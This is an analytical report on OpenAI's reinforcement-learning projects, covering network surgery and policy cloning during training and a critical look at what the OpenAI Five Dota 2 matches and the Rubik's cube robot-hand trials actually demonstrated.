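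However, PPO may not be the best algorithm for this work. *GenPO++* (2026) replaced PPO with a newer algorithm in an existing system for loosening a nut with a robot hand. The newer algorithm learned faster in simulation and reached a higher final reward, and the resulting policy also loosened nuts with a real hand. On a separate humanoid task, PPO took less computing time, training in about 13 minutes compared with 21 for the newer algorithm.

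## Changing an agent during training without starting again

OpenAI Five trained for ten months while its game and code kept changing. A trained network works only with particular inputs, outputs and layer sizes, so many of these changes would normally have forced OpenAI to start again from random parameters. Instead, OpenAI edited the trained network to fit each change without losing skill, a process it called surgery.

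Berner and colleagues give three reasons for the changes. The team kept improving the observations, the network and the training process. It also started with a simplified game and added items and actions over time. Finally, Valve released new versions of Dota 2, and the agent had to play the version its human opponents played. OpenAI switched to version 7.21d only eight days before the match against OG, far too late to train a new agent.

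The published list has changes on 15 dates. Fourteen of them fall between August 17, 2018 and January 23, 2019, or about one every 12 days. Their sizes varied enormously:

| Date | Change | Parameters added |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2018 | Memory layer doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units | 112,932,400 |
| October 3, 2018 | Observation of when Roshan returns | 16 |
| December 14, 2018 | Control of buyback, line-of-sight information and other additions | 272,630 |
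| December 20, 2018 | Game version 7.20 | 28,860 |
| April 5, 2019 | Game version 7.21 | 6,824 |

OpenAI had usually trained each major revision from scratch. The agent that beat a team of strong players in an exhibition match in August 2018 was an exception, because its parameters had been training since June 9, across six revisions (OpenAI, 2018). One surgery dealt with wards, items that let a team see part of the map. The network used the same output to choose where to walk and where to place a ward, and it often dropped wards in the direction it seemed to be walking. OpenAI split this output into two copies that started with the same parameters and could then be trained separately.

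### Adding units without changing the output

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and OpenAI wants to add a third, C. The table shows what each unit contributes to the next layer when the inputs are 2 and 1.

| Unit | Incoming weights | Unit's value | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 6 |
| B (old) | 1.0 and −1.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C (new) | 0.3 and −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

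The output is 8 both before and after the surgery. C's incoming weights are random, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it has no effect yet. For a whole layer, with *W*<sub>1</sub> as the incoming weights, *W*<sub>2</sub> as the outgoing weights and *R* as random numbers, the new weights are

$$\hat{W}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W}_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

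C can still learn. The gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to C's value, 0.2, so the first update moves that weight away from 0. C's incoming weights receive no gradient at first, because they affect the output only through the outgoing weight, which is 0. They start to change once that weight is no longer 0.

If all of C's weights were 0, its value would be 0 too, and none of the weights would ever receive a gradient. With a random outgoing weight, such as 1.5, the output would jump from 8 to 8.3. Across thousands of new units, this noise would make the agent play badly and cause large gradients that destroy what it has learned.

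*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) had introduced a different way to widen a network without changing its output. It copied existing units and divided their outgoing weights among the copies. If B has an outgoing weight of 2, two copies with weights of 1 make the same total contribution. Identical copies would receive identical updates, so the paper recommended adding a little noise unless training already included some randomness. In its image-recognition tests, the widened network learned faster than one trained from scratch and reached the same final accuracy.

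Most of OpenAI's surgeries added observations. The team set the weights from each new input to 0, which satisfies

$$\hat{\pi}(\hat{E}(s)) = \pi(E(s)) \quad \text{for every game state } s$$

Here *E* turns the game state into observations, π is the policy, and the hats mark the new versions. The new agent receives more information but initially acts exactly as the old one would in the same game state.

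Researchers also have to match the old weights to the new network, because adding a feature in the middle of the input list moves every later feature to a different position. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) presents two ways to automate this matching. One switches on a single input at a time and records which weights receive a gradient. The other replaces the network's arithmetic with logical rules that track where each feature goes.

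They tested both methods by adding 12 features per hero to the network that had played OG. Both found every connection between features and weights and transferred 98.68% of the parameters. The logical method took 38 seconds, while the gradient method took 15 minutes. The gradient method also needed specially chosen starting weights to avoid missing connections.

### Doubling the memory layer

The memory layer was harder to widen. It is an LSTM, so its units' outputs also return to it as inputs at the next step, and new units can disturb the old ones. Berner and colleagues saw no way to separate incoming from outgoing weights as in the example above. Random new weights would make the agent play worse, while weights of 0 would keep the new units identical throughout training.

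OpenAI compromised by using random weights much smaller than the existing ones. If C's outgoing weight were 0.01, for example, C would add only 0.002 to the output. The team tried different scales and chose the largest that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill.

An exact solution seems possible in principle. OpenAI could have randomized the connections into the new units and set only the connections from new units to old units and to later layers to 0, so that the old half ran as before. *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning* (2018), which appeared three months after OpenAI's change, describes another exact method. It copies units as in *Net2Net* but adds noise that cancels out, so two copies of B might have outgoing weights of 1.1 and 0.9. This method widened LSTMs from 128 to 256 units on small tasks such as repeating a sequence. It is unknown whether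 either method would have worked better for OpenAI Five than small random weights.

Enlarging a network without changing its output also doesn't guarantee that it will learn well afterwards. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of a language model with 8.5 million parameters in several ways. Adding exact copies of the old units worked best over 16 training steps. Over 128 steps, it still worked best with shuffled data and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Without that randomness, adding units that started out inactive worked better. These runs are very short, but they suggest that a team should briefly train several enlarged versions before choosing one.

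### Restarting training after surgery

After changing the network, OpenAI spent the first several hours playing games and computing gradients with a learning rate of 0, so the parameters stayed the same. Adam scales each parameter's updates using running averages of its past gradients, and those averages needed time to adjust to the new network before learning resumed.

The pause also let the data return to its normal mix of early and late play. If every game restarts at once, the first data covers only the opening minutes, and a 45-minute match takes about 90 minutes because Rapid runs the game at half speed.

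The stored past opponents needed the same surgery, because the machines that ran them used the new code. The current agent can recover from an imperfect conversion through further training, but the opponents' parameters never change, so they would play worse for the rest of the run.

When a new version of the game came out, OpenAI often just switched training to it, and the agent adapted smoothly. Adding new actions was riskier. When OpenAI first gave the policy control of buyback, the policy used it worse than the hand-written rule had. Because both teams now misused buyback in every game, the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to such games, and its skill fell.

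OpenAI changed the agent without restarting training by phasing changes in. When it added a new action, it slowly raised the share of training games that used the action from 0% to 100%. If the agent's TrueSkill rating fell, the team went back and raised the share more slowly.

OpenAI mostly could not remove parts of the network without changing the policy, so it usually kept obsolete observations and set them to constants. This is why the 128 team-spirit numbers remained.

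### Rerun and the cost of surgery

OpenAI trained Rerun from scratch to test how well the final code could do without surgery. During the run, OpenAI changed only four settings: the learning rate, team spirit, time horizon and entropy bonus. Berner and colleagues give both June 12 and July 12, 2019 as the end date. July must be correct, because the run began on May 18, lasted two months and included a planned change on day 42.

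The table compares the compute used to update the networks of OpenAI's Dota 2 agents.

| Agent | Petaflop/s-days | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-against-one bot | 8 | OpenAI |
| Full-game agent, June 6, 2018 | 11 | OpenAI |
| Full-game agent, August 5, 2018 | 35 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Five at the OG match, April 13, 2019 | 770 ± 50 | Berner and colleagues |
| OpenAI Five when training ended, April 22, 2019 | 820 ± 50 | Berner and colleagues |
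| Rerun, 2019 | 150 ± 5 | Berner and colleagues |

Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's training compute and won over 98% of its games against the final version. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. This suggests that a long series of surgeries can leave an agent worse than one trained from scratch.

However, surgery was only one difference between the two runs. OpenAI Five spent its first two months with a much smaller network, and it learned older versions of the game. OpenAI also tested new settings during this run because it lacked the resources for separate trials. In the last days before The International 2018, the team repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement, and later concluded that this was a poor way to choose it. Restarts and reverted changes also took time, so OpenAI Five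 trained for only 180 days of the ten months. No experiment has separated the effect of surgery from these other causes.

The saving is also uncertain. Berner and colleagues calculate that replacing each of the 20 major surgeries with a two-month run would have taken 40 months of training instead of 10. They call the comparison naive, since without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. OpenAI Five used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, enough for about five complete runs like Rerun. Surgery therefore saved compute only if the project would otherwise have needed more than about five full restarts, assuming that earlier versions of the code could have trained as efficiently as Rerun.

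OpenAI could not have begun with Rerun, because Rerun used the final code and settings, which the team developed while training OpenAI Five. Surgery also gave the team a strong agent on which to test each change. Some items matter only in skilled play, so the team would have learned little about them from testing a beginner. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the task and training environment are complete from the start.

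### Why the order of changes can matter

Starting with everything in place also had a drawback. Rerun's agents encountered the item Divine Rapier while they were still learning to play, and it set them back. It did not set back OpenAI Five, which first encountered it on November 28, 2018, after five months of training.

This is path dependence, in which the result depends on the order of the steps as well as the final setup. Berner and colleagues suspected that Rerun's lower team spirit was the cause, but they did not report a test with team spirit at 1.0 from the start. The robot hand gives better evidence that order matters, because policies that began with wide randomization learned more slowly than one whose ranges widened gradually. A team that trains a final agent from scratch may therefore still need to introduce some features late.

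### Cloning the old policy into a new network

OpenAI's robot team also trained its Rubik's cube policy for months while changing the simulation and the network. Akkaya and colleagues gave each type of observation its own small input layer, which produced 512 numbers, and the network summed these outputs element by element. The team could therefore add a new type of observation without changing the size of any later layer.

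That design did not help with larger changes, such as adding a second memory layer. For these, the team used policy cloning, which trains a new network, the student, to imitate the old one, the teacher:

1. The student controls the simulated hand, starting from random parameters.
2. In each situation the student reaches, the teacher computes its own action probabilities and value prediction.
3. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, and the squared difference between the value predictions.
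4. Once the student performs nearly as well as the teacher, ordinary PPO training continues with the student.

The student has to choose the actions because it makes mistakes that the teacher would not. If the teacher chose the actions, the student would see few of the situations that follow those mistakes and would not learn to recover from them.

Akkaya and colleagues reported that cloning worked surprisingly well and that their best policies relied on it. Cloning can transfer skill between networks of any design, provided the available actions stay the same. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that surgery is more limited, because it can't turn a network without memory into one with memory. But cloning transfers skill only from one policy to another, so it can't produce an agent that chooses actions purely by estimating their value.

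| Change | More suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few new observations | Surgery | It can preserve the policy exactly without retraining |
| A wider layer | Either | Surgery is quicker, but a memory layer needs more care |
| A different type of network, or fewer parts | Cloning | The old weights may have no place in the new network |
| New actions | Surgery, with gradual phasing in | The teacher has no probabilities for actions it never had |

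Cloning also takes more computation than surgery, because the student has to play through many simulated episodes with both networks in memory. The robot hand project had no opponents to convert, but for Dota 2, OpenAI would have had to repeat the cloning for thousands of past opponents. With surgery, it could apply the same edit to all of them.

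## What the Dota 2 matches proved

TrueSkill compares an agent only with other programs, so OpenAI also tested its Dota 2 agents against people. The results have been used to support three claims: that OpenAI Five beat the world champions under agreed rules, that it could play the full game of Dota 2, and that scale alone is enough for a program to learn long-term planning. They are strong evidence for the first claim but not for the other two.

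### The one-against-one bot

The 2017 bot played under standard tournament rules. According to OpenAI, that August it beat the former professional Blitz 3–0, the professional Pajkatt 2–1, Arteezy 10–0 and Dendi 2–0. It also beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, 6–0, and he called it unbeatable.

Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. The bot had never played an opponent who did this, so OpenAI added the purchase to its training games.

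OpenAI then invited visitors at The International to beat the bot by any means. In more than 1,000 games, they found three methods:

- They lured newly arrived creeps into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made their hero faster than the bot's, which allowed an early kill.
- Skilled players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five area attacks in quick succession.

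The bot was strong against conventional play but weak against tactics it had not seen in training. OpenAI wrote that the full game would need a system that could handle "totally weird and wacky situations".

### From the exhibition to the world champions

Berner and colleagues list the major matches of the five-player agent. The results give OpenAI Five's wins first.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Rules |
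|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Two games drafted, one with heroes picked by the audience, several couriers |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret (private) | 1–2 | Drafted, several couriers |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Preset heroes |
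| August 23, 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | Preset heroes |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium (private) | 3–0 | Two games with the preset heroes from The International, one drafted |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports (private) | 4–0 | One game with those preset heroes, one drafted, two with the same heroes on both sides |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance (private) | 3–0 | Two games drafted, one "reverse drafted" |
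| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |

OpenAI Five's opponents in the August exhibition ranked in the top 0.05% of players. OpenAI Five won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. The audience deliberately gave it a bad combination of heroes for the third game. The network's estimate of its chance of winning was 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

The second game had already exposed some weaknesses. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a hero that stood still when a spell called Fissure blocked its path. The agents also let invisible opponents escape and often placed wards where they were of little use.

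In these early matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. In normal Dota 2, each team has one courier, which can be killed. OpenAI explained that the extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so its heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI switched to the normal rule only days before The International.

OpenAI did not blame this change for its two losses there. The private match against Team Secret supports that view, because Team Secret had won two of three games two weeks earlier, when the extra couriers were still allowed. Another problem, according to The Wire, was that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up on a large map.

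After August 2018, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. The first game against OG was about even for the first half, and The Register (2019) reports that OG led 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. At about that point, OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane, and its predicted chance of winning rose to 95%. It won in 38 minutes and won the second game in 21.

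Two games are weak evidence of relative strength. A team with only a 22% chance of winning each game would win two in a row about once in 20 attempts. Twelve straight wins are much better evidence, because a team would need a 78% chance of winning each game to do that equally often. This calculation treats the games as independent and equally difficult, which they were not, but it makes luck an unlikely explanation for the win over OG. The claim that OpenAI Five beat the champions under these rules is therefore well supported.

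### The public Arena

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online to learn how exploitable it was and whether people could find ways to beat it reliably. The agent played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 of those teams.

Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI counted as wins. Some left right after the heroes were chosen, before play began.

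| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with abandoned games | 7,215 ÷ 7,257 | 99.4% |
| Win rate without abandoned games | 4,075 ÷ 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 ÷ 3,193 | 0.9% |

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mixes the first two calculations. It reports 4,075 wins, a count that excludes abandoned games, with a 99.4% win rate that includes them.

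The 99.4% figure slightly overstates OpenAI Five's performance, because some people probably left for technical or personal reasons. The 99.0% figure probably understates it slightly, because people often quit games they were losing. Either way, the agent beat nearly everyone who chose to play it.

Neither rate measures how well people could exploit OpenAI Five after practice. The average team played only 2.3 games, while one team won ten in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning ten straight, so that team had almost certainly found a reliable method.

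ONE Esports describes how the winning team beat OpenAI Five. Its players attacked along separate lanes and avoided group fights. They intercepted OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could not finish their attacks. The players used invisibility to escape and to strike buildings, and bought items that did extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its main building once it was exposed.

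Observers had seen two of these weaknesses in August 2018: the reluctance to split up and the poor response to invisibility. Eight more months of self-play had not removed them, probably because the copies the agent played against seldom used those tactics.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against hand-written bots. The results support this, since the first human win came after 459 games and the 115 players who won had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, far above that of ordinary players. But one team's ten-game winning streak shows that a skilled team could beat the agent consistently.

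### Seventeen heroes, drafting and scripts

The most important restriction was the limit of 17 heroes out of 117. Two teams of five can be chosen from 17 heroes in 4.9 million ways, compared with about 22 quadrillion ways from all 117. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in matches between people and programs, records players' complaints about the small hero pool and other simplifications. OpenAI later dropped most of the other restrictions.

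OpenAI replied that more heroes slowed training only slightly, but its experiment with 80 heroes had measured skill with only five of them. It also tested a larger pool more directly, by training with up to 25 heroes for several weeks. The agents reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI suggested that they might need a larger network, more training with the new heroes or a better way of choosing opponents, but it did not have time to test these explanations.

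The small pool also helped OpenAI Five draft. In a draft, teams take turns choosing heroes, and each choice removes a hero from the other team's options. OpenAI Five's network had an extra output that predicted the probability of winning. OpenAI ran the network on the opening frames of every possible matchup and stored the predictions. A search program then picked the hero that gave OpenAI Five the best chance of winning, assuming the opponent made its strongest replies. This exhaustive method would be impractical with 117 heroes.

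Before the first game against OG, OpenAI Five predicted a 52.8% chance of winning, which rose to 65.1% after OG's first pick. These predictions were based on games in which it controlled both sides, so they may not have been accurate against a human team. OG also chose an unusual lineup, which WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes as an attempt to exploit OpenAI Five's supposed weaknesses.

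Drafting can't explain all of OpenAI Five's wins, because it won five of the private games without choosing its own lineup. Three of those games used the preset heroes from The International, and in the other two both teams had the same heroes.

Hand-written rules controlled the courier, item purchases, the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and which items they kept ready for use. The rules for buying shared items also used the network's prediction of which heroes would end the game with the least wealth. When OpenAI varied the shopping lists in training, it added items that people usually buy for each hero. This was the system's only use of data from human games.

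Berner and colleagues believe that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts. According to ONE Esports, Brockman called them "a clear weakness that won't change with training" but also "just a handicap". The scripts gave opponents predictable behavior to exploit, but they also meant the agent didn't have to learn some decisions that human players must make for themselves.

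OpenAI Five trained only in teams made up of its own copies, yet it could play alongside people without further training. This surprised OpenAI, which had expected to need special training for mixed teams, and it is some evidence that the agent's skills extended beyond the games it trained on. But playing with new teammates doesn't show that the agent could play the 100 missing heroes. The claim that it played the full game of Dota 2 is therefore unsupported, and the attempt with 25 heroes is evidence against it.

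### Game data and reaction time

OpenAI Five received the positions, health and items of all visible units at once, directly from the game. A person has to move the view around the map and click on units to collect the same information. *Leveling the Playing Field* quotes the magazine Motherboard, which called the program's advantages "basically cheating" and compared its teamwork to telepathy. Motherboard proposed that the program learn from the picture on the screen instead.

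The comparison with telepathy has some basis in the design. Five copies of the same network controlled the team. They received nearly identical observations, and in the final version they also pooled a quarter of their processed inputs, whereas human teammates have to tell each other what they have noticed and what they intend to do.

OpenAI replied that it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that drawing every frame would have multiplied the computing needed for training. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that the agent saw everything at once but did not think this significantly biased the comparison with people. They reported no test of this, such as matches in which the agent could inspect only part of the map at a time.

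On August 18, 2018, OpenAI also removed observations that it labeled "cheating" in its list of changes. Berner and colleagues do not say what these were. The agents in the August exhibition and the match against Team Secret probably had them, but the agents that played at The International and against OG did not.

The final agent took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event. Typical human reaction time in a laboratory is about 250 milliseconds, and Berner and colleagues think people probably react more slowly during a Dota 2 game. The agent also didn't slow down when more was happening. Its advantage was therefore probably larger than 33 milliseconds. Agents had reacted even faster in June 2018, when OpenAI reported an average of 80 milliseconds. Later agents won more often against stronger teams despite slower reactions, so speed alone can't explain the improvement.

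### Practice and experience

Professional teams had little time to learn how OpenAI Five played, since none of the listed matches lasted more than four games. Team Secret lost its first game in 17 minutes and then won two. Its players may have been adapting, but three games are too few to tell. After OG lost, its captain, N0tail, said in an interview that his team would win at least one of five games and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

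The Arena partly addressed this objection, since teams could play repeatedly for four days. Most teams made little use of the chance, but the one that won ten games in a row did what N0tail had predicted for OG. OpenAI Five trained only against itself, so it learned nothing from these defeats.

*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a summary of AI researcher François Chollet's paper, criticizes how OpenAI Five learned. It calls the agent "a very slow learner by human standards" and says people could beat it after a few days of practice. Some teams did, but 99% of the teams in the Arena never won a game.

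OpenAI Five accumulated about 45,000 years of Dota 2 experience. A person who played eight hours a day for 20 years would accumulate less than seven years of continuous play, so OpenAI Five had nearly 7,000 times as much. OpenAI conceded that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside games and simulations, and named reducing the amount needed as a next challenge.

This objection limits what the matches can show about learning, though it doesn't make the agent a weaker player. A high level of skill after 45,000 years of play doesn't show that a program can master something new quickly. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* reports a similar argument by Julian Togelius and colleagues that most famous victories in games came from systems finely tuned to a single game.

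### Predictions from the network's memory

In June 2018, OpenAI concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances". Winning matches does not prove this, because an agent might attack a tower as part of a plan or only because the tower is nearby. After the Arena, OpenAI said it would investigate how much OpenAI Five relied on snap judgements.

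Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the network's memory layer. They trained small additional networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict events from the memory, such as the destruction of a particular tower. For each step *t*, the decoder learned to produce the value

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\,y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. The value is about 0.61 when a tower will fall in 60 seconds and 0.47 when it will fall in 90. If a 34-second training segment ended before the event, the decoder's prediction at the end of the segment replaced the missing later steps, much as the value network's prediction does in GAE.

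Training the decoders for these events did not change the agent's network, so if they succeeded, the information was already in the agent's memory. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. By then they were also predicting attacks on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a base tower but stopped when an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

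Some predictions were wrong. Shortly before one hero escaped, a decoder gave it a high chance of dying. Berner and colleagues also describe two heroes that seemed likely to destroy a tower until human players chased them away.

Raiman and colleagues also tested agents from different stages of training on 1,000 games of self-play. The longer an agent had trained, the further ahead the decoders could predict correctly. But their accuracy in predicting the agent's own attacks peaked after about 10,000 versions, when OpenAI's agents were still far from their final strength. Accuracy in predicting the enemy's attacks kept improving until training ended at 56,000 versions.

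Raiman and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they refer to minutes in their abstract. The memory clearly held information about what would happen next, but that isn't necessarily a plan. It also held information about where the heroes were, and a spectator who sees five heroes walking towards a tower can predict an attack without knowing their intentions. Raiman and colleagues did not report a comparison with a decoder given only the current game state, which would have been useful. They also did not alter the supposed plan in the memory to see whether the heroes changed course.

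OpenAI Five often paid to revive dead heroes early in its games against OG, which human teams rarely do. According to Player.One, Brockman said this was unsurprising because AI tends to favour short-term gains, whereas human teams plan further ahead.

The matches support the narrower conclusion that agents trained at large scale could beat the champions without hierarchical reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had expected to need. But the agents also relied on a shaped reward for progress toward victory, hand-written rules for buying items, and a search program for drafting heroes. It is unknown whether scale would have been enough without this help. The evidence that the agents planned ahead covers about a minute and a half of a 45-minute game.

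## What the Rubik's cube trials proved

In October 2019, OpenAI announced that its robot hand solved a Rubik's cube 60% of the time, or 20% of the time after the hardest scrambles. Both figures come from the same ten trials, which used a cube containing electronic sensors. In ten more trials that used cameras instead of those sensors, the hand never completed the whole scramble. The trials are strong evidence that a policy trained only in simulation can guide a real hand through dozens of precise movements, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

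### The task

The Kociemba solver computed the moves, and the network carried them out one at a time as flips of the whole cube and 90-degree rotations of the top face. Akkaya and colleagues used only the top face because the others were far harder for the hand to turn.

The network also needed to know where the cube was and how far each of its six faces had turned. Three cameras and a vision network supplied the cube's position and orientation. The face angles were harder to see, because the hand hides much of the cube and a center sticker looks the same after every quarter turn. The team measured these angles in two ways:

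- **Sensors.** The team started with a Giiker cube, a commercial cube that reports its state over Bluetooth. The original detects only full quarter turns, so the team replaced its electronics to track angles to within about 5 degrees.
- **Vision.** The team cut a corner off each center sticker of an ordinary cube, so that the vision network could tell from a single set of pictures which way a face was turned.

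In both setups, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. Even the vision trials therefore depended on laboratory equipment besides the cameras.

### The trials

Akkaya and colleagues started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. This is as hard as solving the same scramble, and it avoids mistakes in setting up the cube. Every trial used the same sequence of 43 steps (26 rotations and 17 flips), so the team did not need the solver. If the hand finished the sequence, it began undoing the steps in reverse order. A trial ended when the hand completed 50 steps, dropped the cube, or spent 128 seconds on one step.

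The team ran ten trials with each of four policies on the sensor cube, then ten more with the best policy using vision:

| Policy | Training time | Source of face angles | Mean steps | Median steps | Reached 22 steps | Reached 43 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | About 2 weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR | About 2 weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 3 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
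| ADR, extra large | Months | Sensors | 17.8 | 12.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, largest | Months | Sensors | 26.8 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, largest | Months | Vision | 12.8 | 10.5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The 60% figure is the share of trials in which the best policy completed at least 22 steps, about half the sequence. The first 22 steps contain 15 rotations, so OpenAI described the figure as the success rate for scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo, although the hand did not attempt a separate set of easier scrambles.

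The first half of this sequence also needs unusually few flips because it consists mostly of half turns, which take two rotations with no flip between them. Its 15 rotations need only 7 flips, while the other 11 need 10. A different scramble with 15 rotations could need up to 14 flips, and the 60% figure might not apply to it.

The hand finished all 43 steps in 20% of trials. In their blog post, Akkaya and colleagues called the scramble "maximally difficult" because no cube needs more than 26 rotations to solve. But only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion arrangements need that many, and the team had drawn its scramble at random using official competition software. The hand had to make 26 rotations, but the arrangement almost certainly had a shorter solution.

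### How uncertain the success rates are

With only ten trials, luck could have changed these percentages considerably. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For six successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which six or more successes would have a 2.5% chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

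The solution is *p* ≈ 0.26. The upper limit, the rate at which six or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance, is about 0.88. So the true rate behind OpenAI's 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The same method gives 3% to 56% for two successes in ten, and 0% to 31% for none.

These intervals account only for chance, not for how the results might change with other scrambles or another copy of the hand. The percentages were also sensitive to where the team set the thresholds, since one trial ended at 21 steps, two at 22 and one at 42.

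Counting individual steps makes better use of the data. With the sensor cube, the best policy completed 268 steps and failed 8 times, so it succeeded on about 97.1% of the steps it attempted. Even a small failure rate adds up over a long sequence:

$$0.971^{43} \approx 0.28$$

At that rate, the hand would finish the full sequence about 28% of the time, which is consistent with two successes in ten. To finish nine times in ten, it could fail on only about one step in 400. The hand was also slow, averaging 6.6 seconds per flip and 11.8 seconds per rotation, so a complete solve would take about seven minutes.

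With vision, the same policy completed 128 steps and failed 10 times, a success rate of 92.8% per step. At that rate, it had about a 4% chance of finishing all 43 steps in a given trial, so zero successes in ten trials is unsurprising and doesn't show that a full solve with vision was impossible. This estimate assumes that every step is equally risky, which is only roughly true. Five of the trials ended after 3 or 4 steps, while the other five lasted for 17 to 31.

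The difference probably arose because the vision network measured the face angles less accurately than the sensors did. A face that is too far out of line locks the faces next to it. On real pictures, the team's best vision network misjudged the angle of the top face by about 14 degrees on average, while the sensors were off by about 6 degrees. During training, the simulator treated the faces as aligned only if each was within about 6 degrees of straight.

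### Tests with disturbances

The team also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a stuffed giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances.

The team filmed these tests but published no measurements. In the paper, Akkaya and colleagues wrote that the policy could still perform multiple flips and rotations in every condition. In their blog post, they made the stronger claim that it could perform most flips and rotations, though not at its best. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* reported that the hand solved the cube while wearing the glove, with its fingers tied and while the giraffe prodded it. OpenAI had not claimed a complete solve under any of these conditions.

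The films show that the policy wasn't replaying a fixed set of movements, which would probably have failed once the team tied the fingers. The team also saw the hand turn the wrong face, turn it back and continue, or change its grip after the cube slipped. But without counts, nobody can tell how much the disturbances reduced the hand's success rate. OpenAI measured the policy's response to sudden changes only in simulation.

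### The dispute of October 2019

Four days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called OpenAI's post misleading and published a list of objections. Wiltz (2019) summarized the main ones in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*. The hand had not worked out the solution itself, it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, and OpenAI had not shown that its skill extended to other objects. OpenAI had also modified both the hand and the cube. Marcus considered the work impressive but thought the title should have referred to manipulating a cube instead of solving one.

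The solver received the most attention. According to the computer vendor Exxact, three of Marcus's seven points concerned it, although OpenAI had named Kociemba's algorithm prominently in both the paper and the post. Irpan thought the solver hardly mattered, because it didn't make the manipulation any easier. Solving the puzzle was not the difficult part, since purpose-built machines could already solve a cube in 0.38 seconds.

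However, Irpan criticized OpenAI's video, which never mentioned the solver. Its narrator said that OpenAI did not tell the algorithm how the hand needed to move the cube. Irpan found this consistent with the truth but likely to confuse viewers, though he believed OpenAI had oversimplified in good faith. The Next Web cites a Washington Post headline that wrongly credited the hand with learning to solve the cube on its own, "Just Like A Human".

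Irpan cared more about the sensors. He had assumed that the 60% figure came from cameras alone, and he could not find a correction anywhere in the post. The table compares the paper with the post as it stood in 2026:

| Fact | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Existing software chose the moves | Yes | Yes |
| The 60% and 20% figures came from the cube with sensors | Yes | No |
| With vision, the figures were 20% and 0% | Yes | No |
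| Each figure came from ten trials of one scramble | Yes | No |
| Motion capture tracked the fingertips | Yes | No |
| The team cut the center stickers for the vision trials | Yes | In a footnote |
| The team did not measure the effect of the disturbances | Yes | No |

The post mentions the sensor cube only as one of several prototypes leading to a regular Rubik's cube, so a reader could easily conclude that the success rates were for the regular cube. This omission was more serious than any about the solver, because it hid the weakest part of the system.

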